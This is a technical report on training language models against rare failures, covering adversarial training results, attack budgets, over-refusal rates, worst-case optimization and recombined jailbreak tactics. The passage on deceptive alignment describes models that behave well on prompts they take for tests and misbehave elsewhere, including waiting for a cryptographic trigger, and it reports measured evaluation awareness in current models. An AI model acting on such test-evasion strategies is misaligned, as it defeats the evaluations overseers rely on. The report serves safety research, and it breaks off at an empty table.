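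The results for Qwen2.5-14B are more encouraging. Inpainting's success rate fell from 92% with CAT to 14% with DAT, and each of the four other attacks succeeded on at least 14 requests with CAT but at most 8 with DAT. This suggests some transfer to attacks that differ from the training prompts, although DAT also made this model refuse more harmless requests. None of the five attacks translates requests or specifically puts them in the past tense, so these results don't show whether DAT fixes the failures that motivated it.

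### Which generated prompts helped?

Two further tests varied the diffusion prompts. Inpainting succeeded on 54% of requests against the trained Llama model with one prompt per behavior, and on 22% with 16. The number of behaviors stayed the same, so the improvement came from covering more ways to ask for each one.

Hu and colleagues also trained one model on the 16 most effective prompts per behavior and another on the 16 least effective. Both sets came from the same 1,000 generated candidates per behavior, so only the selection differed. After they adjusted for how readily the models answered harmless requests, the first model resisted inpainting on 78% of requests and the second on 39%. Training on just one effective prompt per behavior gave 46%, which is still higher than the result for the 16 least effective.

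This is direct evidence that how often each prompt is used in training matters, as well as which prompts the generator can produce. A broad generator may produce mostly prompts on which the model already behaves well, so training on a random sample of them could waste most of the effort. But the test in this experiment also used inpainting, so the results don't show that training on the most effective prompts is also best for resisting other attacks.

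Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the training risk and the true risk in their approach. If the training loss never exceeds M in absolute value, and the diffusion model's prompts differ from the true ones by an average total variation distance of at most ε, the gap is at most 2Mε. For a loss between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.01, the gap could be as large as two percentage points. The bound could certify a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ only if ε were below 5 × 10⁻⁹, far more accuracy than anyone could expect from a language model. It can justify using a better generator to reduce common failures but gives no assurance about rare ones.

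### Training against a learned attacker

DAT's prompts stay fixed while the model changes, whereas in self-play the attacker and defender train together, so the prompts change too. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a large version of self-play in which one attacker trains alongside a varied collection of defenders. It reports that the defenders became more robust during training, including in held-out tests.

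When only the attacker trained, it improved mainly against the defender it was facing and did worse against others. Training against many defenders counteracts this, but even the self-play attacker adapted to its opponents. When the researchers tried successful attacks from one model on eight others, some failed. A stored collection of attacks may therefore cover much less than the attacker that wrote it could.

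*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found more transfer between models. Its best attacker, trained against GPT-4.1 and allowed several turns of conversation, succeeded 90–91% of the time against that model and 82–93% against three models it had not trained against. The two results may differ partly because an attacker in conversation can adapt to a new model, while a stored prompt is fixed.

A penalty needs training on some attacks to protect the model against others. An attack's success on several models doesn't show that this will happen, only that the models share a weakness. In the experiment on diffusion prompts, Hu and colleagues found that inpainting prompts transferred between models much better than GCG or Best-of-N attacks did, yet training on them without perturbations left Llama open to Best-of-N.

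An attacker model's training can also waste part of the input distribution by making the model refuse to write attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* reports that 25% of the "attacks" sampled from an attacker built on Llama-3.1-8B were refusals, compared with 7% for a version of Llama altered to refuse less. Until developers filtered them out, the refusals in the first case would take up a quarter of a penalty's weight without testing the defender on anything harmful.

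### The cost in refused requests

A model can resist every attack by refusing every request, so resistance means little unless the model is also tested on harmless requests. Hu and colleagues used XSTest, a set of prompts designed to reveal exaggerated caution. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 66.0% | 74.8% |
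| CAT | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| DAT | 46.4% | 46.4% |

Adversarial training made both models considerably less helpful on these prompts. Training Llama on generated prompts instead of standard requests didn't reduce its helpfulness further. Increasing the number of generated prompts per behavior from one to 16 didn't noticeably change its compliance either, which stayed around 40% in that test. Llama's lower compliance therefore seems to come from training it to refuse harmful requests, whatever their wording. But Qwen complied eight percentage points less often when trained with DAT than with CAT, so some of its greater resistance to attack under DAT may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

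Hu and colleagues adjusted the balance between helpfulness and resistance to attacks by varying how strongly training held Llama to its original behavior on ordinary conversations and how many steps it used to find each perturbation. At settings where DAT's compliance was close to the original model's, it resisted inpainting about as well as earlier adversarial training methods did at their own settings, which was poorly. Keeping the original level of helpfulness therefore meant giving up much of DAT's advantage.

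How many users would notice depends on how common such prompts are in deployment, which these compliance rates don't measure. If one deployment prompt in a thousand resembled those in XSTest, the drop from 66.0% to 46.4% would add about 20 wrongful refusals per 100,000 prompts. On a service that mostly handled medical or security questions, the number could be far higher.

A wrongful refusal also does less harm when the system can replace the rejected output. Redwood's classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless story continuations, both before and after adversarial training. Human judges still rated the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones, because the system could discard a continuation and generate another. If an assistant refuses a harmless question, generating another reply may only produce another refusal.

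## What is missed when an adversary, or the model itself, chooses the prompt?

The attacks in these training experiments came from known methods with fixed budgets. A real attacker can send any prompt and needs only one that works. A penalty averaged over a distribution gives little information about how the model behaves on any one prompt.

### One chosen prompt

For an attacker who always sends the same prompt x, the shift bound derived earlier guarantees only that

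$$f(x) \le \frac{p_D}{D(x)}.$$

Suppose a developer has trained a model until its failure probability under deployment traffic is 10⁻⁸, and an attacker has a prompt that makes up 10⁻¹² of that traffic. The bound on the model's failure probability on this prompt is then 10⁻⁸/10⁻¹² = 10,000, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Even if the model failed on this prompt every time, the prompt would account for only a ten-thousandth of the penalty. To guarantee that the attack works at most 1% of the time, the developer would have to reduce the total failure probability to 10⁻¹⁴.

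More accurate estimation would not help. A model that always fails on x and never fails elsewhere has a failure probability of exactly D(x), so the bound cannot be tightened without more information about the model.

The average does limit how many common prompts can be reliable attacks. In this example, at most 10,000 prompts with a probability of 10⁻¹² or more can make the model fail every time, because that many would account for the entire average of 10⁻⁸. For prompts with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, the limit is 10⁵², which is too high to offer any protection. Attackers usually write long, unusual prompts, to which D gives the least probability.

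### Attackers who have to guess

Most attackers don't start with a working prompt. If Q is the distribution of an attacker's prompts, we can measure what the attacker knows by the smallest number of bits b for which

$$Q(x) \le 2^b\,D(x)$$

holds for every prompt. An attacker with zero bits sends the same mix of prompts as everyone else, and each further bit at most doubles the chance of success. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, an attacker needs at least 26.6 bits to be sure of success with one prompt. Training that lowers the failure probability to 10⁻⁹ raises this to 29.9 bits.

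Bits don't measure effort, though. If each token of a 20-token attack has a probability of one in a thousand given the tokens before it, someone can gain about 200 bits by pasting the attack from a website.

An attacker who knows little can also make many attempts. If n tries are independent draws from D and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

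| Number of tries | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 million | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 63% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 99.995% |

Here a lower average helps a great deal, as long as attackers have a limited budget. An attacker needs about 690,000 tries for an even chance of success at p = 10⁻⁶, and 6.9 million at 10⁻⁷. If each try costs a tenth of a cent, the price rises from $690 to $6,900, which would put off some people but not a well-funded group. Limits on each account help in the same way, but separate attackers' tries add up. At p = 10⁻⁶, a thousand people with 100 tries each have a 9.5% chance that at least one succeeds, the same as one person with 100,000 tries, and anyone who succeeds can publish the prompt.

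If the tries aren't independent, the chance of at least one success is still at most np, provided that each try, taken alone, follows D. This condition fails when an attacker sends one promising prompt repeatedly. The chance of success is then 1 − (1 − f(x))ⁿ, which depends on that prompt's elicitation probability, f(x), and not on p. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply to the worst rewrite of the question about xenophobia was 0.19, so ten tries would have an 88% chance of success. With the original wording, the chance in ten tries would be about 1 in 100,000.

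### Attackers who learn from the answers

An attacker who can read the model's replies may be able to find a failure that random prompts would almost never trigger. For example, a failure might require 20 particular choices, such as a persona, a language and a pretext, with ten equally likely options for each. A random prompt has all 20 right with probability 10⁻²⁰. But if the replies become slightly more compliant whenever one choice is right, the attacker can find the right choices one at a time, in at most 200 tries.

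The failure probability is 10⁻²⁰ whether or not the replies give this help, because the model's behavior differs only on near misses, which the detector counts as harmless. A developer could use a detector that gives graded scores and penalize partly compliant replies too. The preliminary finding that penalizing mildly bad outputs also reduced severe ones suggests this might help, but that experiment involved no adaptive attacker.

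Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 generally found that defenses that withstood fixed sets of attacks often failed once attackers adapted to them. Wu and Hilton point out that training against one method of searching for failures generally protects only weakly against other methods. A penalty that averages over one attacker's prompts may therefore leave the model vulnerable to other attackers.

### Noise and attacks on image classifiers

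Evidence from images suggests a closer link between the average and the worst case. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compared classifiers' error rates on randomly distorted photographs with the size of the smallest deliberate change that causes a mistake.

The link is exact for a linear classifier, whose errors all lie on the far side of a flat boundary. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. If the boundary is at distance d, the error rate is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Solving for the distance gives

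$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, away. A deliberate change can therefore be more than 20 times smaller than a typical random one and still cause an error.

This distance grows very slowly as errors in noise become rarer. At an error rate of one in a billion, the formula gives a distance of 0.60 to the nearest error, still only about a ninth of the distance to a typical noisy copy. To increase it to 5.54, the distance of a typical noisy copy, a developer would have to lower the error rate to about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹.

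Ford and colleagues found that several neural networks tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a larger collection of photographs) behaved much like linear models. For each image, they measured the noise level that caused 1% errors and used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the nearest error the attack found was close to what a linear model would predict from that noise level. Training on noisy images also gave moderate protection against deliberate changes, and adversarial training reduced errors on noisy images. This supports the Alignment Research Center's hope that making failures rarer on random inputs also makes them rarer in practice, at least for images.

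Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for every classifier. If the error rate in noise is μ (and below one half), at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A penalty would need a result in the other direction, that a classifier with very few errors in noise has none near the original image. This is false in general, because a tiny failing region right beside the original image would hardly change the error rate.

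In one of their ImageNet examples, a photograph of a panda, the rate of one kind of error under noise roughly predicted the distance to the nearest error of that kind, but not to the nearest error of any kind. The classifier mistook 0.1% of noisy copies for a miniature poodle. From that rate, the linear formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. A search for any error found one at 0.024, where the classifier's answer was "indri", a kind of lemur.

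The average was more useful for exposing bad defenses. Ford and colleagues tested several published defenses that other researchers had shown to be ineffective. These defenses made errors harder for standard attacks to find but didn't remove them. None had reduced errors in Gaussian noise, so testing with random noise would have raised suspicion early. But the test would also have wrongly cast doubt on one adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits, which resisted small deliberate changes better but did no better in noise.

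### Why the link is weaker for prompts

Gaussian noise changes every pixel a little, but there is no such thing as a slightly different token. The closest equivalent is to count how many tokens an attacker would have to replace. For a token-level distribution over prompts of k tokens, McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about independent variables, implies that the average distance from a random prompt to the nearest failing one is at most

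$$\sqrt{\tfrac{k}{2}\,\ln\tfrac{1}{p_D}}$$

replacements. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, this is 14 tokens out of 20, or 102 out of 1,000. An attacker who replaces 14 of 20 tokens has practically written a new prompt, so for short prompts the result means very little. For long ones it is more informative, but it describes random tokens and does not extend to deployment traffic, where each word depends on the others. Like the theorem about images, it also says only that failures must be nearby, never that they are far away.

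Ford and colleagues assume that noise leaves the correct answer unchanged, which is reasonable for a slightly grainy photograph of a panda. But with text, a single word can reverse the correct answer. For example, an assistant that deletes the backups is right to do so if the request was "Delete the backups" and wrong if it was "Don't delete the backups".

Attackers on language models have no reason to stay close to an existing prompt. They can translate a request, which changes almost every token but keeps the meaning, or invent a new situation. Developers of image models can defend against small changes to a photograph because the attacker wants the result to look like the original, but attacks on language models usually have no original prompt to defend in this way.

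### When the model behaves well only in tests

A model can also fail selectively without an attacker. The Alignment Research Center calls a system deceptively aligned if it is malign but pretends to be benign. Such a system would behave well on prompts it takes for tests and look for chances to cause harm on prompts it judges to be real.

A simple formula shows what a penalty does to such a model. Suppose the model never fails on a prompt that it classifies as a test and fails with probability g on any other prompt. If it classifies a share t_D of the prompts in D as tests, then

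$$p_D = g\,(1-t_D).$$

Training can lower this product by reducing g, which removes the harmful behavior. It can also raise t_D by making the model better at recognizing the prompts in D, just as adversarial training sometimes made sleeper agents better at recognizing their triggers. If the training prompts look different from real ones, better recognition reduces the penalty to almost nothing and leaves the model as dangerous as before.

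If the training prompts look exactly like real ones, the model can't raise t_D without also treating more real prompts as tests and behaving well on them. Both ways of reducing the penalty therefore make deployment safer. This is a reason to care whether D resembles deployment, besides measuring how often users encounter failures.

A deceptive model that can't tell tests from deployment could instead act harmfully at random, as the Center mentions in a note. The rate could be too low to show up in training but high enough to cause a catastrophe eventually, since models usually run for much longer in deployment. In the formula, t_D is then zero and p_D equals g for every D. The choice of prompts hardly matters, and the whole difficulty is estimating a very small g.

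### A distribution that covers every real prompt

The Center supports a tail-risk penalty, arguing that even a deceptive model that is very good at spotting tests will sometimes mistake one for real deployment. It will therefore fail more often than a benign model, which fails only by accident. Wu and Hilton suggest making the distribution D wide enough to give every possible deployment prompt some probability, however small, and estimating whether the model would ever cause a catastrophe on a prompt from D.

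Hilton described how an estimator might find three neurons in the model that waits for 2032, each of which checks a different detail of the newspapers. The estimator might also find that the model misbehaves when all three are active. If the neurons are independent and each is active on one in a thousand of the randomized newspapers, the estimated failure probability is 10⁻⁹.

This works only if harmless models never set off the detector, as Wu and Hilton require. The Center notes that if false alarms are more common than a deceptive model's mistakes, the estimate cannot separate deceptive models from harmless ones.

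The wider D is, the harder this condition is to meet. In Hilton's example, false alarms must be rarer than about one in a billion. Under a uniform distribution over 20-token prompts, a model that misbehaved only on sensible prompts would have a failure probability of at most about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁵, by the earlier rough guess, so false alarms would have to be rarer still. Penalizing the logarithm doesn't avoid the problem, because if false alarms have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, adding a 10⁻⁶⁵ risk of real failures changes the logarithm by only about 10⁻⁴⁵.

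Real catastrophes may well be that rare by accident. If a harmful plan needs 100 specific steps, and a harmless model would produce each of them by chance 1% of the time, it would write the whole plan with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Detector errors are the bigger problem, because a flawed detector can mistake a harmless output for a catastrophe. Nobody can check by sampling that a detector is wrong on fewer than one in 10⁶⁵ outputs, so in practice the detector's reliability limits how wide D can usefully be.

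### A prompt that the testers cannot write

The Center gives a counterexample to its own proposal, in which a deceptive model avoids mistakes altogether by waiting for a signal that nobody can fake. Suppose the model knows it will one day receive a particular prompt, x, which offers a good opportunity for harm. If the testers don't know about x, or can't produce it, they can't determine how the model would respond to it.

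One of the Center's examples is a cryptographic puzzle that the model predicts someone will solve, such as factoring RSA-2048, a published 617-digit product of two unknown primes. The model could behave perfectly until a prompt contains both primes, which it can check by multiplying them. Testers can't write that prompt today, but it may become easy once computers are powerful enough.

Randomizing the details, as with the newspapers, doesn't help here, because a forged newspaper can be convincing without being correct but only the correct factors pass the check. Each factor has about 309 digits, so a prompt with a blank for 309 random digits contains one of them with probability about 10⁻³⁰⁹. This is more than zero, so the distribution is wide enough in Wu and Hilton's sense, but it is too small to detect against any realistic rate of false alarms.

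The Center's other example is a prediction about the future based on obscure principles of sociology that the model has worked out but the testers haven't. A prompt containing such a prediction might be short and ordinary, but the testers would have no reason to give it much weight.

The Center accepts that neither added noise nor better red teams will detect every case of this kind. It hopes to understand the distribution of future prompts as well as the model does, so that if the model expects x, the estimate gives x a correspondingly high probability. The Center relates this to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, for which it has no complete solution. Choosing D would then depend on a method for reading the model's beliefs, and the penalty would be only as good as that method.

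An implicitly defined distribution, as Hilton suggested for hash functions, could in principle cover the puzzle. A developer could specify "prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors, but only someone who already suspected that the puzzle used that number would think to do so. If researchers found the check by studying the model's internals, they could try to remove it directly, without a distribution.

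### Can current models recognize tests?

Deceptive models of this kind are hypothetical, but researchers can already measure whether models distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real ChatGPT conversations, replays in which it wrote a new final reply to a past conversation, and several conventional tests. They gave each complete conversation to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether the conversation was a test. Two other monitors read the reasoning the model wrote before replying. One looked for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, and the other looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

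| Source of the conversation | Copy calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

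The copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

Suppose a model recognized tests as well as this copy did, and misbehaved on one in 10,000 of the prompts it didn't regard as tests and never on the others. Its failure probability would be about 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ in real use, practically the same in the replays, and only 10⁻⁸ on the tests for scheming. A penalty on the scheming tests would start out almost 10,000 times too low. GPT-5.2 may not behave like this, but it recognizes tests well enough to make such behavior possible.

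The replays look somewhat reassuring, because the copy labeled real and replayed conversations as tests about equally often. But Williams and colleagues did not ask it to tell the two apart, and a model trained to do that might succeed. The comparison also used GPT-5.2's own past conversations. When developers replay an older model's conversations, the new model reads earlier replies it would not have written, which may reveal the replay. Imitated tools can be another clue, as they were in the coding tasks when the imitator had no extra resources.

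However, the copy had two advantages over a model in use. It was given the finished reply as well as the prompt, and it was explicitly told to look for a test. The first column therefore shows what the model can recognize when asked. The other two columns are closer to what it considers unprompted, but they miss anything it recognizes without writing it down.

Outside evaluators have found similar signs in other models. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples and reasoned about grading in 48%. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in its tests than elsewhere. According to Forkast, a technology news site, Apollo found awareness of alignment testing in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol.

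Transformer, a publication about AI, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so its true rate of evaluation awareness may be higher. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

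Recognizing a test is a problem if it changes what the model does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of tests that judge alignment by behavior. Williams and colleagues also found that reasoning about being tested appeared to affect GPT-5.2's decisions more often in conventional alignment tests than in replays.

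### How recognizable are the three kinds of prompt?

Williams and colleagues did not test random tokens or prompts from a red-teaming model as separate groups, so comparing the three distributions is partly guesswork. Token-level prompts are almost certainly the easiest to recognize as artificial. A model that misbehaves only when it classifies a situation as real would behave well on practically all of them, so a penalty would need an estimator that can find the harmful behavior without relying on samples. Nobody has yet built one for trained language models.

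Prompts from a red-teaming model probably vary widely in how much they look like tests. Those that openly ask for something harmful, or that set up a neat moral dilemma, share many of the signs by which models recognized conventional tests. Generators trained on public logs may do better. Igor Ivanov, who designs tests for scheming, says he has made tests that models can't distinguish from production data, though this is his own assessment.

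A developer could also select for realism by asking a copy of the target model which generated prompts look like tests and dropping those. If the copy judges only 1% of the prompts to be real, training on just that 1% would raise the average of 1 − t_D from 0.01 to nearly 1. For the hypothetical deceptive model, the penalty would then respond a hundred times as strongly to g. But a deceptive model's copy might deliberately give wrong answers, so a different model would be a safer judge.

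On the evidence so far, replayed deployment traffic is the hardest of the three kinds of prompt for a model to recognize as a test. But most conversations give a model little opportunity to do serious harm. A model that waits to misbehave until it controls the servers it runs on would behave well in a million replayed chats about recipes and spreadsheets, even if it believed they were all real.

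## Can one penalty combine several prompt distributions?

Deployment traffic reflects how often users encounter a failure, while a red-teaming model produces attacks that rarely appear in traffic. A developer who wants both can penalize failures under a mixture. To draw a prompt from a mixture, we pick distribution i with probability w_i and then sample from D_i. If p_i is the failure probability under D_i, then

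$$D_{\text{mix}}(x) = \sum_i w_i\,D_i(x), \qquad p_{\text{mix}} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i.$$

The support of the mixture includes every prompt in the support of any component with positive weight. No term in the second sum is negative, so w_i p_i can't exceed p_mix, and therefore

$$p_i \le \frac{p_{\text{mix}}}{w_i}.$$

This is the earlier shift bound with K = 1/w_i. If red-team prompts make up 1% of the mixture and a developer reduces the failure probability on the mixture to 10⁻⁸, the failure probability on the red-team prompts is at most 10⁻⁶. If the developer had reached 10⁻⁸ on traffic alone, the best possible bound for the red-team prompts in the three-region example would have been 10%.

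The guarantee also covers any other mixture of the same components, because a mixture's failure probability can't exceed that of its worst component. It doesn't cover a single chosen prompt. It also doesn't cover a red-teaming model that changes after training, because the new version generates a different distribution of prompts.

### Three failing regions under an equal mixture

The table shows the three invented failing regions under an equal mixture of token-level, traffic and red-team prompts. It also shows each region's share of the gradient when the developer instead adds the logarithms of the three failure probabilities.

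| Failing region | Probability under the mixture | Share of the mixture penalty | Share with added logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense strings | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01% | 33.3% |
| Everyday requests | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1% | 33.6% |
| Crafted attacks | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 99% | 33.0% |

Equal weights produce nearly the same penalty as red-team prompts alone, because the model fails on those prompts far more often. The nonsense strings contribute only a small share of the penalty, but that can be enough to make repairing them worthwhile. If λ is one million and each repair adds 0.01 to the rest of the loss, as before, repairing the nonsense strings lowers the penalty term by 0.33. All three repairs are then worthwhile, which was not the case with any of the three distributions alone. The weights matter more when training time is limited, because a failing nonsense string appears only once in three million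 prompts from the mixture, while a successful crafted attack appears once in 300.

A developer could equalize the three contributions by giving red-team prompts a weight of only 0.005%. But the guarantee for those prompts would then be 20,000 times weaker than p_mix, and the weights would need adjusting whenever training changed one of the failure probabilities. Adding logarithms makes this adjustment automatically, because

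$$\nabla \sum_i \log p_i = \sum_i \frac{\nabla p_i}{p_i}.$$

Each component's gradient is divided by its own failure probability, so a component with rare failures counts as much as one with common failures. Taking the logarithm of p_mix instead would leave the shares in the third column unchanged.

The drawback, as with averaging log f(x) over prompts, is that the penalty keeps rewarding reductions in a component's failure probability, however small it already is. A developer can limit this by penalizing log(p_i + ε_i), where ε_i is an acceptable failure probability for that component. Once p_i is far below ε_i, reducing it further barely lowers the penalty. The developer also has to estimate each p_i separately, and an estimate that is a thousand times too low could make that component's gradient a thousand times too large.

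### When some failures do more harm

Equal attention makes little sense if the model's failures on nonsense strings only produce gibberish while crafted attacks extract dangerous instructions. A developer can account for this difference by giving each kind of failure k a cost c_k and penalizing the expected harm,

$$\sum_k c_k\,p_{D,k},$$

where p_{D,k} is the probability of that kind of failure under D. Suppose a failure on an everyday request costs 1 and a successful crafted attack costs 10,000. Under deployment traffic, the everyday failures then contribute 10⁻⁶ and the crafted attacks 10⁻⁵, so the attacks make up about 91% of the penalty, up from 0.1%. The prompt frequencies are still those of real use, so the total is the harm expected from each prompt. The developer can use red-team prompts to estimate the second term, with importance weights where the prompt probabilities are known.

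Severity weights magnify the effect of detector errors. If the detector labels one everyday failure in a thousand as a successful attack, those mistakes add 10⁻⁵ to the penalty, as much as the real attacks do. With these weights, enough mild failures also count as much as one catastrophe. For catastrophes in the Alignment Research Center's sense, which must never happen, a limit on their probability fits better than a weighted penalty.

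If developers don't choose weights deliberately, the makeup of their data will determine them. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation attacks needed against a safety-trained version of the small model Qwen3-4B. The amount varied about fivefold between categories, with harassment and bullying at one end and cybercrime at the other. Safety training had increased this amount most for harassment, misinformation and general harm. *Risk Under Pressure* suggests uneven training data is the likely cause, since some categories get more than three times as much coverage as others.

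### Training against the worst component

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the single distribution D with a set of distributions, and trains the model to do well on whichever member of the set is worst for it. If the set contains every mixture of the components, the worst member is always a single component, because an average can't exceed its largest term. The training problem is then

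$$\min_M \max_i\, p_i(M).$$

In the three-region example, taking the maximum puts all the weight on red-team prompts until their failure probability falls from about 1% to one in a million, where the other two components start to matter. Comparing the raw probabilities is a little odd, since a red-teaming model is meant to make failures common. It would be more sensible to divide each p_i by a tolerated level before taking the maximum.

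*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) compared this approach with fixed weights on ordinary classification tasks. One dataset, Waterbirds, combines photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so a classifier can score well on average by using the background. The table gives each model's accuracy on its worst group.

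| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling from each group | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair color in photographs) | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Sampling groups equally corresponds to mixing prompt distributions equally. Equal sampling nearly matched worst-group training on Waterbirds but did worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI, where it overemphasized the rare group to the detriment of the others. Worst-group training lowered average accuracy, from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds.

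A better choice of fixed weights may not close this gap. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), some set of fixed weights always leads to the best worst-case model. Neural networks don't have convex losses. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which the best model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a model with a loss of 1.0. Their algorithm therefore changes the weights during training. After each step, it multiplies a group's weight by an exponential of that group's loss, then rescales the weights to sum to one. This adds less than 5% to the running time. For failure probabilities around 10⁻⁶, the exponential would be so close to 1 that the weights would barely change, so a penalty would need to rescale the probabilities or use their logarithms.

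The method failed when the networks fitted their training data perfectly. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 100% in training but 41.1% in testing, no better than with ordinary training. With no training errors left in any group, changing the groups' weights had no effect. Stopping training early solved the problem, as did stronger regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its data too closely. A penalty on a fixed list of prompts could fail in the same way once the model has learned the list. Drawing new prompts at every step would help.

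### Distributions close to D

A developer without a list of components can instead use every distribution within some distance of D. The choice of distance determines whether these distributions can include prompts that D lacks. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) explains that a limit on the KL divergence or the modified chi-squared divergence keeps them within D's support. If D is a traffic log, prompts missing from the log are therefore excluded, however large the set. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) points out this shortcoming for observed data in general.

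For rare failures, these sets add even less than that suggests. Suppose each prompt definitely passes or fails. The worst distribution within KL divergence r of D then has the failure probability q that solves

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p_D} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p_D} = r,$$

provided r is small enough that failure isn't certain. The only property of the model in this equation is p_D, so training against the worst case ranks models exactly as p_D does. At r = 0.128, a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ gives a worst case of 1%, and 10⁻⁹ gives 0.86%. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, describes the general result: a limit on the worst-case probability is equivalent to a different limit on the ordinary one. The set does change the ranking when elicitation probabilities lie between 0 and 1, because the worst distribution then favors prompts with higher values, as a tilted distribution does.

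A Wasserstein ball around D can include distributions with prompts that D lacks. Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If we measure distance by the number of tokens replaced, a ball of radius 0.1 allows one replacement in 10% of prompts or ten replacements in 1% of them. If every prompt in D is at least five replacements from a failure, no distribution in the ball has a failure probability above 0.1/5, or 2%. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes the two extremes. At radius zero, the ball contains only the observed sample. Once the radius reaches the largest distance between any two prompts, the ball contains every distribution that puts all its probability on one prompt, so the penalty becomes a search for the worst prompt.

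The distance between prompts is hard to measure, because the number of replaced tokens is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Distances between embeddings may capture meaning better, but they depend on the model that computes them. Hu and colleagues used similar embedding perturbations in training, but they set no limit on the distance and controlled the attack only through the number of search steps.

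Sagawa and colleagues warn that sets defined by a distance can be too pessimistic, so the model is trained for distributions that would never occur. Using a few meaningful groups avoids this by restricting how the prompts can change. A developer could also choose from a family of distributions with adjustable parameters. For instance, the Alignment Research Center suggests picking the mean and covariance of a Gaussian input distribution to maximize the estimated failure probability, then training the model to minimize it. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies DRO to language models, but its experiments concern changes in which answers people prefer, not changes in prompts.

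### Recombining attacks from real conversations

Some methods combine sources within a single prompt, which can produce prompts that a mixture of those sources would not contain. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) took attack tactics from real users and had language models recombine them. They started with single-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged, and kept about 16,850 prompts that drew harmful replies from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then identified about 105,000 uses of tactics in the whole set, and these fell into 5,688 distinct groups, such as adding a content warning or disguising a request as humor.

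To write an attack, they picked several tactics at random and asked a language model to apply them to a harmful request. Filters removed results that had drifted off topic or become harmless. Combining tactics greatly enlarges the support, since 5,688 tactics can form 16 million pairs and up to about 4 × 10²² sets of seven. Picking them at random also discards the original frequencies, so a combination's weight no longer reflects how often users try it. The support still has gaps, because attacks the moderation filter missed could not contribute tactics.

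The attacks were more varied than those from PAIR, the rewriting attack. Against GPT-4, they succeeded at least once on 79.9% of requests, compared with 78.6% for PAIR. When Jiang and colleagues looked for up to five distinct successes in 30 tries, the average success rate was 60.1%, compared with 44.9% for PAIR.

They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on different parts of the resulting data. In the table, "direct" prompts state a request plainly, and "disguised" prompts use the tactics. Every set except the one marked "harmful only" also includes harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones.

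| Safety data added to ordinary training | Attack success, direct requests | Attack success, disguised requests | Harmless disguised requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
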